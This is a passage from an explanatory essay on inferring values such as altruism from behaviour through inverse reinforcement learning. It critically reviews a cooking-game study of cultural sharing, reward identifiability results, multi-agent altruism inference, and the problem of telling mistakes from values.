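The effect of receiving help is better established because players were randomly assigned to receive it. Players who met the generous bot in Round 2 shared significantly more in Round 3 than in Round 1, which the researchers describe as a twofold increase. Players who met the selfish bot shared about as much as before. One minute with a helpful partner therefore changed sharing by about as much as the groups differed, which suggests that a player's altruism weight is not a fixed trait. Among players who had received help, those on the political left shared more in Round 3 than centrists did, although the researchers estimate that they would need 205 people in each political group to be confident about this difference.

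### From onions to a reward function

Oliveira and colleagues trained their agents on Round 1 alone. They cut the recordings into traces, each running from when a player picks up an onion to when the player drops it in the pot or on the bridge. They also removed every moment when the player stood still, so a player who hesitated at the bridge looks the same as one who walked straight past. This left 2,958 traces, from which they made four training sets. One contained the Latino players' traces and another the White players' traces. The other two were an altruistic set of traces that ended at the bridge and a non-altruistic set of traces that ended at the pot.

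A list of 18 numbers describes each step of a trace:

| Feature | Numbers |
|---|---|
| Player's position relative to the onion store, the bridge and the stove | 6 |
| Direction the player is facing | 4 |
| Player's place on the shortest route to the stove, onion in hand | 4 |
| Is there an onion on the bridge? | 1 |
| Are there onions in the pot? | 1 |
| Does the player have an onion? | 1 |
| Does the other chef have an onion? | 1 |

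The researchers chose these features by judgement and adjusted them based on training results. The features do not include the call for help, the scores, the time left or how far the other chef has to walk. The researchers suggest that the inferred reward function may implicitly capture a concern for fairness, since the player on the left is helping someone in a worse position. They cannot test this with their data, because the other chef is worse off in every trace.

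A small neural network with 200 hidden units takes the 18 numbers and outputs a single reward. The researchers trained it with the neural-network form of maximum-entropy IRL described earlier, and used proximal policy optimisation, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, to find the policy in each round. They judged each reward function by how closely the resulting policy's paths matched the players' paths. Because the aim of training was to match the players, an agent that shares more after learning from people who shared more shows that the algorithm worked, but not that the reward function describes why those people shared.

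The researchers compare the groups using scaled values for individual features. Onions in the pot have a high value in both groups' reward functions. With that value scaled to 1, the other chef having an onion is worth 0.08 in the function inferred from White players and 0.27 in the one inferred from Latino players. An onion on the bridge is also worth more in the function inferred from Latino players.

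These numbers are hard to interpret as altruism weights. A neural network has no single altruism weight, and the article doesn't explain how the researchers reduced their network to one number per feature. Their table gives no margins of error. The two weights differ by a factor of more than three, although the sharing rates differ by a factor of only 1.7.

Another difficulty is that the demonstrations never show the bot receiving a gift. A sharing trace stops when the onion reaches the bridge, before the bot can pick it up, so any onion the bot holds during a trace must have come from an earlier gift or its own store. Yet the researchers later treat the value of "the other chef has an onion" as a measure of the players' concern for others. Generous players would probably have met a bot with an onion more often, because of their earlier gifts, so the feature could still separate the groups,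 but only indirectly.

### The sharing ratio

The researchers summarise each reward function with a measure they call the *sharing ratio*. For a trace $\tau$ with $n$ steps, they rescale the reward of each step to lie between 0 and 1 and take the average:

$$\text{ART}(\tau) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n} \text{norm}(r_t), \qquad \text{sharing ratio} = \frac{\text{ART}(\text{sharing trace})}{\text{ART}(\text{cooking trace})}.$$

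A higher ratio means the function gives more reward for carrying an onion to the bridge relative to carrying it to the pot. The function trained on altruistic traces had the highest ratio, followed by the Latino, White and non-altruistic functions. Even the non-altruistic ratio was above zero, because both kinds of trace earn some reward from features they share, such as holding an onion.

The order of the ratios is easier to interpret than their size. Suppose that a sharing trace averages 0.3 and a cooking trace 0.6, for a ratio of 0.5. If the rescaling had included one very bad state that extended the range downwards to twice its size, the same traces would average 0.65 and 0.80, and the ratio would be 0.81 even though the agent's preferences were the same.

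The ratio also compares average rewards per step and does not count gifts, whereas an agent maximises its total discounted reward. An agent with a ratio of 0.8 therefore does not necessarily share four onions for every five it cooks. The University of Washington (2025) announced that the agent trained on Latino data "gave away more onions than the other agent". That may well be true, but the article's evidence for its comparison is the ratio and two illustrated examples of play, not a count of onions.

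### New kitchens

The team next applied the reward functions, without further training, to six kitchens with different layouts. Sharing took fewer steps than cooking in three of the new kitchens, about as many in one, and more in two. The Latino function had the higher sharing ratio in all six. Both functions had relatively high ratios in the original kitchen and in the three new ones where sharing took fewer steps.

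Sharing therefore also required a shorter walk than cooking in the original kitchen, where the players made their choices. Because they never faced a gift that required a longer walk than cooking, any prediction about such gifts is an extrapolation.

A reward function makes such an extrapolation possible, because it assigns reward to an onion on the bridge wherever the bridge is. This also makes the result unsurprising, since the function learned from Latino participants assigned more reward to the features connected with giving, and those features exist in every layout. A more demanding test would have put people in the new kitchens and checked whether a longer walk reduced their sharing as the agents' reward functions predicted, but the researchers report no human play in these layouts.

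### Keeping or donating money

The most ambitious claim concerns *second-order generalisation*, the researchers' term for transfer to a problem with few or no surface similarities to the original game. Here the new problem is the *keep-or-donate task*, which has no kitchen. At every step, an agent with an income decides whether to keep its money or give one unit to a poorer agent. The first agent starts with 5 units and the poorer one with 2. At each step both pay expenses of 1 unit (with probability 0.8) or 2 units (with probability 0.2). Every 6, 8 or 10 steps the first agent receives 5, 10 or 15 units, and the poorer one receives 2. An episode lasts 100 steps.

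Expenses average 1.2 units a step, while the agent earns about 1.25 and the other about 0.25. Over an episode, the agent can therefore spare roughly 10 units, including its starting balance, while the other falls short by more than 90. The agent cannot keep the other solvent without going broke itself, so it has to decide how much of its own security to give up.

Oliveira and colleagues transferred the players' values to this task by hand, as they acknowledge. They turned "the other agent has an onion" into "the other agent has the resource", and "onions in the pot" into "I have the resource", and kept the inferred values. They also added a penalty of 1 for an empty balance, which was not derived from any player's choices. A program then learned each agent's policy by Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each state by trial and error.

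The translation from onions to money is questionable. The researchers treat onions as a limited resource, but the game supplied unlimited onions and the players were short of time. An onion in the pot is also closer to money already spent than to money in the bank. The feature list included "the player has an onion", which seems a more natural counterpart to "I have the resource", and using it would probably have produced different weights.

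With the inferred values alone, having money rather than none is worth 1 per step to the agent, but it is worth 2 if the penalty applies at every step with an empty balance. The table shows how many more steps with money the other would need to gain before the agent gave up one of its own, ignoring discounting.

| Agent | Weight on the other having money | Steps needed without the penalty | Steps needed with the penalty |
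|---|---|---|---|
| Non-altruistic | 0 | No number is enough | No number is enough |
| White | 0.08 | 12.5 | 25 |
| Latino | 0.27 | 3.7 | 7.4 |
| Fully altruistic | 1 | 1 | 2 |

On this reading, the designers' penalty halved the other agent's relative importance, so even the "fully altruistic" agent gives its own solvency twice as much weight as the other agent's.

The Latino agent donated more often than the White agent over 100 episodes. In sample episodes, the agents tended to give when their own balance was high and the other player's had run out. The Latino agent still donated more often when the researchers doubled the episode length or changed the expense probabilities.

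The mathematics almost guarantees this order. Let $A$ be the expected return that a policy earns from the agent's own balance, including the penalty, and let $B$ be the expected discounted number of steps in which the other has money. Write $L$ for the best policy with weight 0.27 and $W$ for the best policy with weight 0.08. Since each policy is best for its own weight,

$$A_L + 0.27\,B_L \ge A_W + 0.27\,B_W \quad\text{and}\quad A_W + 0.08\,B_W \ge A_L + 0.08\,B_L.$$

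Adding the two lines gives $0.19\,(B_L - B_W) \ge 0$, so the other agent has money at least as much of the time under $L$ as under $W$. The agent can bring this about only by donating. With 0.27 entered for one agent and 0.08 for the other, only a failure of Q-learning or an odd pattern of donations could have reversed the result, even if the two numbers had been chosen at random.

The considerate timing of the gifts has a similar explanation. The reward function depends only on whether each balance is above zero, so a spare unit is worth little to a rich agent and a good deal to one with nothing. Any agent with a large enough positive weight will therefore tend to give when it is rich and the other is broke. This pattern comes from the task's rules, not from the players' behaviour in the cooking game.

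San Diego State University's *A new way to teach AI cultural values* (2026) describes the agents as applying what they had learned to charitable giving. The agents did use numbers from the game, but no people played the donation task, so whether the values carry over from one setting to another is untested in humans. Nobody knows whether Latino players would give more money than White players, or whether someone who shares onions also shares money.

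Oliveira and colleagues propose this test, and say that a mismatch would mean the agent was "culturally misaligned". As a reason to expect a mismatch, they cite the anthropologist Lee Cronk, who found that Maasai men in East Africa played a standard trust game differently when he framed it in terms of a local tradition of gift-giving. If framing can change how people play the same game, a weight inferred from what they do with onions in the cooking game may not predict what they do with money.

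### Whether this is more than imitation

A program trained to copy each group's moves would also have produced one agent that shares more and one that shares less. Oliveira and colleagues raise this point and respond with the usual argument for IRL over copying, which is that values attached to features still apply in situations nobody has demonstrated. They add that more abstract features might let the values apply even more widely.

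The reply is right that a reward function can carry over to new tasks. A program that had learned only to walk to the bridge would have nothing to do in a task without one, while a weight on another's possessions could still apply. But the experiments do not measure this advantage, because the researchers report no results for a copying program in the six kitchens. In the donation task, people decided how to translate onions into money, and they could have done the same for a copying program by telling it to give away money as often as its group gave away onions. That program would donate at a fixed rate, even when it was nearly broke. The agent with a reward function would adapt to how much money it had, which makes it better designed in this respect, but data on human behaviour would be needed to show which of the two acts more like the players.

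A second advantage, the researchers claim, is that people can read the values of individual features and check them as a system keeps learning. This depends on features with clear meanings, and the researchers designed theirs by hand for a single game. They suggest that future systems should learn general features from many tasks, but note that such features may be hard to interpret. Features that transfer better to new tasks could therefore be harder for people to read and check.

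The researchers acknowledge that they studied only two groups and one kind of behaviour, in a game with one obvious way to be kind, whereas real decisions may have no clear right answer. They do not know how much data an agent would need to adapt to a new group, or whether it could do so in real time. The senior author, Rajesh Rao, nevertheless told the University of Washington that he expects the approach to scale with more data, and that a company could tune a model to a culture's values before deploying it there. Meltzoff, according to Joseph, calls the work an initial "proof of concept".

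Oliveira and colleagues warn that an agent tuned to a culture could learn any prejudice and discrimination common in the group, along with its generosity. They also warn that someone could use an agent that mimics a cultural identity to win people's trust. They suggest filters on what the agent learns from and on what it does, to block discriminatory or illegal behaviour. Someone would have to write the rules for those filters, because the method fits a reward function to a group's behaviour without distinguishing prejudice from kindness.

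## Why one behaviour fits many rewards and many motives

The players' moves in the cooking game do not show why they left onions on the bridge, and a longer recording of the same kitchen would not have shown it either. A reward function is *identifiable* if unlimited data would single it out, but behaviour in one environment is almost never enough to do so. Some of the reward functions that fit the behaviour are trivial variants of one another, but others attribute opposite motives to the same person.

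### Changes to a reward function that leave behaviour alone

A constant reward, such as zero everywhere, fits any behaviour, as Cao, Cohen and Szpruch point out in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021). The Boltzmann choice model rules out constant rewards for a player who lifts the shelf nine times in ten, because it predicts that a player with nothing to gain from either action will choose at random.

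Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, because it multiplies every policy's return by that number. Rewards therefore have no natural unit, so claiming that a person cares about a colleague's welfare as much as their own first requires a scale for comparing the two people's rewards.

*Potential shaping* is less obvious. Give each state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and add to the reward for each turn the discounted potential of the state it leads to, minus the potential of the state it starts from:

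$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that this never alters which policies are optimal. Over a whole game, the added terms come to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\bigl(\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\bigr) = -\Phi(s_0),$$

because the potential of every state after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. All policies lose the same amount, $\Phi(s_0)$, so the best one stays the best. Ng and his co-authors also proved the converse. Any change other than positive rescaling and potential shaping can make an agent act badly in some environment, unless the designer knows more about where the agent will be used.

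### One rescue, several motives

The two-state warehouse is enough to check this. Suppose the player gains 1 for each parcel and 0.5 for each turn that begins with the colleague free. Never lifting the shelf has a value of 10, and lifting until the colleague is free has a value of $8.78 \times 1.5 = 13.17$, so the player lifts the shelf.

Now give the stuck state a potential of 0 and the free state a potential of 5. A turn that begins and ends with the colleague free gains $0.9 \times 5 - 5 = -0.5$, which cancels the 0.5 for the colleague's freedom. A turn in which the shelf comes up gains $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$. Under the shaped function, the player gets 1 for each parcel, 4.5 at the moment of rescue, and nothing afterwards for the colleague's being free. Never lifting is still worth 10, and the value $V$ of the rescue satisfies

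$$V = 0.8\,(4.5 + 0.9 \times 10) + 0.2 \times 0.9\,V,$$

which again gives 13.17. The original function describes concern for the colleague, while the shaped one describes someone who likes the moment of success.

The reward can also be given for effort instead of success without changing behaviour. A lift succeeds four times in five, so the bonus of 4.5 is worth 3.6 per attempt on average. A player who gains 3.6 from every attempt to free the colleague, whether or not the shelf moves, behaves exactly like one who gains 4.5 only when the attempt succeeds. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, call this change a redistribution, because it moves reward among the possible outcomes of an action and keeps the average the same.

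If the potential of the free state is set to 10, the player loses 0.5 for every turn the colleague is free and gains 7.2 from each attempt to lift. This player resents the colleague's freedom but enjoys lifting enough to carry out the rescue anyway. The rescue is still worth 13.17, so an observer cannot tell from behaviour in this warehouse even whether the altruism weight is positive or negative.

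The ambiguity remains even when players make mistakes. Within each state, shaping and redistribution change the value of every action by the same amount, so the Boltzmann probabilities stay the same. Skalse and colleagues prove that, for a Boltzmann player with a known $\beta$, these two changes account for all of the remaining ambiguity. A player who never errs leaves more ambiguity, because the observer learns only which actions are best and not by how much. The frequency of a mistake shows how much worse that action is than the best one, provided people make mistakes in the way the model assumes.

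Cao and colleagues measure the size of the gap. They assume a player who follows the maximum causal entropy model, and show that the observer can choose any number $v(s)$ for the value of each state and still find exactly one reward function that fits:

$$R(s,a) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}T(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The warehouse has two states and two actions, so its reward function consists of four numbers. The policy gives only two numbers, the probability of lifting in each state, so two degrees of freedom remain. One adds the same constant to every reward, which is harmless. The other is the difference in potential between the stuck and free states, and changing it turned concern into resentment in the example above.

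### What a change of environment reveals

Reward functions that lead to the same behaviour in one warehouse can lead to different behaviour in another. The table gives the value of rescuing the colleague under three of the readings, in the original warehouse and in two altered versions. In the second column, the shelf is so heavy that a lift succeeds one time in ten. In the third, the shelf has its original weight, but the game ends after each turn with probability 4/9, so a one-turn delay reduces a parcel's value by half instead of a tenth.

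| What the player gains besides parcels | Original | Heavy shelf | Game likely to end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 for each turn the colleague is free | 13.2 | 7.1 | 1.3 |
| 4.5 when the shelf comes up | 13.2 | 7.1 | 4.9 |
| 3.6 for each attempt to lift it | 13.2 | 23.7 | 4.9 |
| *Value of never lifting, for comparison* | 10 | 10 | 2 |

With the heavy shelf, an agent that had inferred enjoyment of lifting would keep lifting it, while the other two would deliver parcels. When the game is likely to end soon, only the agent that had inferred concern would deliver parcels, because the colleague would have little time to enjoy being free. An observer who saw a person act in all three warehouses could tell the motives apart.

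A new action can cause worse trouble, such as letting the player push the shelf back onto the colleague. An agent that gains 4.5 from each rescue and has no penalty for trapping someone would trap and free the colleague over and over, because this is worth 18.8, compared with 10 for delivering parcels. Full potential shaping prevents this by subtracting 5 when the colleague goes from free to stuck. But nobody in the original warehouse could trap the colleague, so the demonstrations contain no information about that penalty. Ng and colleagues found that some well-known "bugs" in hand-written bonuses also arose because the bonuses did not come from a potential.

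Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result. If rewards can depend on an action's outcome, a reward function can explain behaviour perfectly in one environment and still assign any average reward to an action whose odds differ in another. A player who gained 18 from each failed lift and nothing from a successful one would also average 3.6 per attempt in the original warehouse, but would average 16.2 with the heavy shelf. The theorem holds only when rewards can depend on outcomes. It describes which reward functions fit the data, so an algorithm with a sensible rule for choosing among them may do much better. However, that rule comes from the designer, not the player.

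Cao and colleagues prove a more encouraging theorem for rewards that depend only on the state and the action. If an observer sees behaviour driven by the same reward function under two discount factors, or under two sufficiently different sets of transition probabilities, then at most one reward function fits both, apart from an added constant. In the warehouse, changing the odds of a successful lift is sufficient. The observer still has to know $\beta$ and the discount factors. In practice, the two environments also have to differ substantially. Otherwise, Cao and colleagues note, small errors in the estimated policies can become large errors in the reward. An observer would learn almost nothing if the success rate of a lift changed only from 80 to 79 per cent.

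Skalse and colleagues treat this ambiguity as harmless when every reward function that fits the data leads to the same result in the intended application. An agent that will only work in the original warehouse can therefore use any of the functions above, but the choice matters for an agent meant to behave well somewhere new and for a researcher who wants to know why people help. The cooking-game experiment had both of these aims, but it trained its agents on the moves of players who had all played in one kitchen.

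### Separating concern for others from other motives

A person may also help in the hope of later gain. Suppose the freed colleague hands the player a parcel every other turn, and the observer's model omits this. A player who wants only parcels then gains an average of 0.5 a turn from the colleague's freedom, exactly the amount the observer would attribute to concern. An experimenter could test for this motive by having the colleague go home once free. Testing for enjoyment of the task requires a different change, such as altering the shelf. Unlike the other two motives, concern depends on what the other person wants.

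Villin and Dimitrakakis (2026), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, built a method on this feature. Each player $i$ has an *intrinsic reward* $r_i$, which covers everything the player wants for themselves, and an altruism weight $\lambda_i$. In a group $g$ of $n$ players, the reward that player $i$ maximises is

$$R_i^{g}(s,\mathbf a) = r_i(s,a_i) + \lambda_i\,\bar r_{-i}(s,\mathbf a),$$

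where $\mathbf a$ lists everyone's actions and $\bar r_{-i}$ is the average of the other $n-1$ players' intrinsic rewards. The model comes from the altruism scale that the psychologist Jack Sawyer proposed in 1966. A weight of 1 means that the player values the others' average welfare as much as their own, 0 means indifference, and −1 means that harm to others is worth as much to the player as an equal benefit to themselves. If everyone in the group has a weight of −1, the rewards sum to zero and one player's gain is always a loss to the rest. If everyone has a weight of $n-1$, they all maximise the same total.

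The model represents the motives separately, with enjoyment of lifting in $r_i$ and concern in $\lambda_i$. It doesn't need a term for later gain, because the players look ahead and account for how the others will respond. Villin and Dimitrakakis assume that the players have reached a *quantal response equilibrium*, in which each player's policy is the Boltzmann response to the policies of the others.

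They first suppose that the observer knows every altruism weight and watches a single group. Their proposition states that the intrinsic rewards are then identifiable only up to potential shaping:

$$\tilde r_i(s,a_i) = r_i(s,a_i) + \gamma\sum_{s'}T^{\pi_{-i}}(s'\mid s,a_i)\,\phi(s') - \phi(s).$$

Here $\phi$ is any potential function, and $T^{\pi_{-i}}$ gives the probability of each next state when the other players follow their usual policies. From one player's point of view, the others are part of the environment, so the ambiguity is the same as for a lone player. It also carries the same danger as the 3.6 for each attempt to lift, because the added terms cancel only while the other players behave as they did during the demonstrations. If an observer infers a shaped version of someone's reward and a new partner then joins the group, the inferred reward may be wrong.

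The remedy is to watch each player in more than one group, because a change of partners changes the environment without anyone rebuilding the game. Villin and Dimitrakakis take $n+1$ players, of whom $n$ play at a time, and suppose that the observer sees each of them in two groups, $g$ and $g'$. Their main theorem says that the observer can then recover every altruism weight exactly, and every intrinsic reward up to a constant, if and only if a rank condition holds for each player:

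$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma T^{g}_{a_1} & I-\gamma T^{g'}_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma T^{g}_{a_m} & I-\gamma T^{g'}_{a_m}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S|-1.$$

Here $m$ is the number of actions available to the player, $|S|$ is the number of states, and $T^{g}_{a}$ is the table of transition probabilities the player faces when taking action $a$ with the partners in group $g$. The matrix has $2|S|$ columns. If its rank is $2|S| - 1$, the only shaping that would be undetectable in both groups is an added constant. This requires the partners in the two groups to behave differently enough. Three groups can cover everyone, so the observer needs only one player more than the game requires.

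Two colleagues in the warehouse show why this works. The first wants to get out from behind the shelf, but the second went there for a nap and would rather stay. A player who enjoys lifting frees both, while a player who cares about colleagues frees only the first. An observer who sees only the first case could raise the estimate of the player's altruism and lower the estimate of the player's enjoyment of lifting to compensate. That adjustment predicts the wrong behaviour with the second colleague, and no single value for the enjoyment of lifting fits both cases. The observer also cannot fix the mismatch by changing the estimate of what the colleagues want, because their own behaviour constrains it.

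The proof also assumes that the partners' expected rewards vary from state to state, although the theorem does not list this as a condition. If the partners want nothing for themselves, any altruism weight fits, because caring about people who are never better or worse off does not change the player's behaviour. This can happen even when the rank condition holds, because such partners may still help or hinder the player. The assumption about rewards is mild, but an experimenter who used bots as partners would have to give them visible needs.

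### Tests with simulated players

Villin and Dimitrakakis tested the idea on programs rather than people, and set the programs' rewards and altruism weights themselves. They wrote two Bayesian inference methods. The direct method takes a candidate set of rewards and weights, computes the equilibrium those would produce, and calculates how probable the demonstrations are under that equilibrium. The policy-based method first estimates the players' policies from the demonstrations, then favours rewards under which each policy is close to the Boltzmann response to the others. This avoids computing an equilibrium for every candidate.

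The main test used randomly generated games with 512 states and five actions. Three players from a pool of four took part at a time, and their altruism weights ranged from −5 to 5. Each method received 200 recordings of 1,000 steps, either all from one group or divided among the four possible groups. Errors were scaled so that guessing has an expected error of 1. The policy-based method had an error of 0.024 with several groups and 0.352 with one. Two existing methods, which could use only one group, had errors of 0.855 and 3.313.

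The direct method, however, had only a slightly higher error with one group (0.059) than with several (0.040), although in theory a single group leaves the rewards ambiguous. The likely explanation is the prior information built into the methods. Both assumed that intrinsic rewards lie between 0 and 1, which excludes many of the shaped alternatives. In the appendix to their 2025 preprint, Villin and Dimitrakakis also report that the estimates of intrinsic reward were no better than guesses when they made the prior over rewards nearly uniform. But in the four-player games, the direct method became less accurate as the number of recordings grew, and using several groups helped a great deal.

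The errors are also larger than they look. If a guess is a random draw from the range −5 to 5, an error of 0.024 corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.6 in the altruism weight. That is accurate enough to tell a devoted player from a hostile one, but 0.6 is also the difference between indifference and considerable concern, and most people probably fall in that range.

According to the preprint's appendix, inference was hard when the simulated players were either nearly random or nearly perfect, which fits the earlier point that mistakes carry information. It is unclear how noisy the players were in the main tests, because a small $\beta$ means erratic choices in the paper's formulas but confident choices in its description of the prior.

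A second test used a small kitchen modelled on *Overcooked*, with three simulated chefs who worked in pairs. One chef gained reward by delivering soup, another by cooking it, and the third by both. All were indifferent or mildly antisocial, with altruism weights between −0.25 and 0, and might block a colleague's way to the pot. Villin and Dimitrakakis inferred the chefs' intrinsic rewards from 1,000 recordings. They then replaced one chef in a pair with an artificial partner that maximised the replaced chef's inferred reward plus the other chef's inferred reward multiplied by a chosen weight between −8 and 8.

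With recordings from all three pairs, the remaining chef did better as the chosen weight rose, almost exactly as if the partner had known the chefs' true rewards. The method produced helpful partners from recordings that contained no helpful behaviour. Partners built with a rival method, MAMQL, were meant to be altruistic but did not help the other chef, and in some cases a higher weight left that chef worse off. A higher weight makes a partner pursue its estimate of what the other chef wants more strongly, even when that estimate is wrong.

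The comparison with MAMQL is uneven because MAMQL learned from only one pair of chefs. When the policy-based method was also limited to one pair, its error in the remaining chef's welfare rose from 0.025 to 0.330, compared with MAMQL's 0.450. Most of the policy-based method's advantage therefore came from watching the chefs in different pairs.

Unlike in the human cooking game, where the agents learned how generous to be from the players, the demonstrations here are used only to infer what each chef wants. The designer decides how much weight the artificial partner should give to what others want. An agent built this way need not inherit the spite of the people it watches, but nothing in the recordings can justify the designer's choice of weight.

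### What would have to hold for people

The theorem assumes that players know one another's intrinsic rewards. Villin and Dimitrakakis consider this reasonable for people who know each other, but most experiments recruit strangers. A player who wrongly believed that the napping colleague wanted to get out would lift the shelf out of concern, and the observer would conclude that the player enjoys lifting.

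The altruism weight must also stay the same from one partner to the next. Much of the argument depends on this assumption, because it lets the observer compare behaviour across groups. The assumption is doubtful for people, who care more about their friends than about strangers. In the human cooking game, players changed how much they shared after just a minute with a generous partner. If a player's weight can differ between the two groups, the observer has two unknowns instead of one, and a difference in behaviour may reflect a difference in affection. Villin and Dimitrakakis leave weights that depend on the history of play to future work.

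A single weight on the average of others' rewards also cannot represent some familiar motives. Someone who wants equal shares will give to a partner who has less and take from one who has more, and no fixed $\lambda_i$ fits both choices. Someone who helps because a rule requires it may also help the napping colleague, and their choices would then look like those of a person who enjoys lifting.

The simulated players all shared one $\beta$, but some people choose more carefully than others. If people also care more about some partners than about others, the lack of a natural unit for reward becomes an obstacle. We could double one player's intrinsic reward and the weights that player puts on others, and halve both that player's $\beta$ and the weights others put on that player, without changing any choice probability in any group. A statement such as "she cares about him half as much as about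 herself" is then meaningless without an assumption about how to compare her rewards with his.

The amount of data is a more practical difficulty. The random games supplied 200,000 steps of play and the kitchen a million, all from players whose rewards and weights never changed. People would learn, tire and get to know one another long before they had played that many steps. A human study would need a much smaller game and partners chosen to differ sharply in what they want, so that a few rounds with each were informative. The researchers would also have to ask the players what they thought their partners wanted.

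## Telling mistakes from values

Suppose a player in the warehouse goes on delivering parcels while the colleague behind the shelf calls for help. She may not have heard the call, she may have meant to help but been tempted to deliver one more parcel first and regretted it when the game ended, or she may not care about the colleague. The recorded states and actions are the same in all three cases. If she heard the call and acted on her values, the weight $w$ that she puts on the colleague's freedom is at most 0.14. If she did not hear it, $w$ could be anything, and if she gave in to temptation, $w$ could be well above 0.14. An agent that learns from her choices will free trapped colleagues if it infers that she gave in to temptation, but not if it infers that she was indifferent.

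Rewards are ambiguous even when people choose well, but an observer can reduce that ambiguity by watching them in several environments. It is harder to tell whether people are choosing well, because a player who never listens for calls will miss them in every warehouse.

### Splitting behaviour into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, worked out how far this doubt extends. Their argument rests on four premises:

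1. Behaviour is the joint product of a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy, so that $p(R) = \pi$. The planner contains all of the person's skill, bias and confusion.
2. Observation can reveal the policy $\pi$ and nothing more. Armstrong and Mindermann let the observer know the whole policy, including what the person would do in situations that never arise, so further watching adds nothing.
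3. The observer knows nothing in advance about which planners people have.
4. The intended pair, meaning the planner and reward function that people would judge reasonable, is not the simplest pair that produces the policy.

The first three premises imply that every reward function fits every policy, because a planner that always outputs $\pi$ produces the observed behaviour whatever reward function it is paired with.

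For the player who never lifts the shelf, all of these pairs fit perfectly:

| Planner | Reward function | What the reward function favours |
|---|---|---|
| Delivers, whatever the rewards are | 0 everywhere | Nothing |
| Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for delivering, 0 for lifting | Delivering |
| Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for delivering, 0 for lifting | Lifting |
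| Means to help but gives in to temptation | 1 per parcel, 0.5 per turn with the colleague free | Parcels and a free colleague |
| Reverses the sign of every reward, then plans like the one above | −1 per parcel, −0.5 per turn with the colleague free | No parcels and a trapped colleague |

The first three pairs are degenerate because they only restate the policy. The last pair, the anti-rational counterpart of the one above it, describes someone who wants the opposite of what the tempted player wants and is systematically bad at getting it.

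An agent in this position can't protect itself by being cautious. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a theorem by Everitt and colleagues, which implies that whatever the agent does, some reward function remains under which its loss is at least half the worst possible loss.

### Why simplicity does not pick out the intended pair

When many hypotheses fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a given object. Suppose the shortest program for the player's policy is 10,000 characters long. For any pair that fits, applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy. This takes only a short extra instruction, so no pair can be much shorter than 10,000 characters. The degenerate pairs need only the policy and a line or two more, so they are close to the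 minimum length.

Adding two minus signs to the intended pair's program, one to the planner and one to the reward function, produces its anti-rational twin. The two programs are almost equally simple, so simplicity cannot be used to distinguish a player who values the colleague's freedom from one who values the colleague's captivity but consistently acts against that value.

Armstrong and Mindermann prove these results for any programming language that can express a few basic operations briefly. A condition like this is necessary because someone could design a language in which the intended pair is a single character. Counting a program's running time as well as its length does not favour the intended pair either.

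They argue for the fourth premise but leave it as a conjecture. A reasonable account of a person has to record the size of each bias, and these sizes follow no obvious rule. For example, anchoring, in which an irrelevant number affects how much people will pay for something, seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. This detail makes the intended pair longer than the policy alone. If the conjecture is false, the intended pair could be about as simple as the degenerate ones, but it and its twin would still be equally simple.

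People judge one another's motives every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions* that they did not learn from observing behaviour. These are beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational. An algorithm that infers a reward function from human choices needs such assumptions too.

It could also use evidence other than behaviour, contrary to the second premise. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice calling Bob's bet with a strong poker hand. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will win. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and judge from his confident manner that he has the better hand. The two reward functions are exact opposites. Someone who could observe her reasoning procedure could tell whether she was using the cards or Bob's manner, but only if they knew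 what each part of the procedure stood for. In a simulated warehouse, recording where the player looks might show whether she noticed the colleague, but not whether she cared.

### Building a known bias into the model

Another reply is to reject the third premise. Psychologists know some of the ways people make mistakes, so an observer can consider only planners that make those kinds of mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015) did this for temptation and false belief in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*.

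They modelled temptation by *hyperbolic discounting*, in which a reward $d$ steps away counts for $1/(1+kd)$ of its full value, where $k$ sets how impatient the person is. Under hyperbolic discounting, unlike the exponential discounting used so far, a person's preference between two future rewards can change as the rewards get closer. For example, someone may prefer 110 dollars in 31 days to 100 dollars in 30, but take the 100 dollars when the thirtieth day arrives.

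In their main example, a person looking for lunch can choose a vegetarian café or either of two identical doughnut shops. The following numbers are invented to illustrate the model. Let $k = 1$, and let a doughnut be worth 6 and the café 15. One doughnut shop is 3 steps away. The café is 6 steps away by a route that passes the other doughnut shop after 4 steps, or 8 steps away by a detour that passes neither doughnut shop.

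At the start, the café by the short route is worth $15/7 \approx 2.14$ and the nearer doughnut $6/4 = 1.5$, so the person sets off for the café. At the door of the second doughnut shop, the doughnut is worth its full 6, while the café, still two steps away, is worth $15/3 = 5$, so the person goes in. Evans and colleagues call this agent *Naive* because it fails to foresee its own change of mind. A *Sophisticated* agent foresees that the short route will end in the second doughnut, worth only $6/5 = 1.2$ as valued from the start. It takes the detour to the café, worth $15/9 \approx 1.67$, over the nearer doughnut, worth 1.5.

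An observer can use this reasoning in reverse to infer what a person values. If a Naive person passes up the nearer shop and then stops at the further one, the café must be worth more than 10.5 to them, or they would have gone straight to the nearer shop. It must also be worth less than 18, or they would have walked on. The observer concludes that someone who ate a doughnut values the café more. An observer who allowed only for random error would have to treat the route as a mistake or assume that the person especially likes the further shop.

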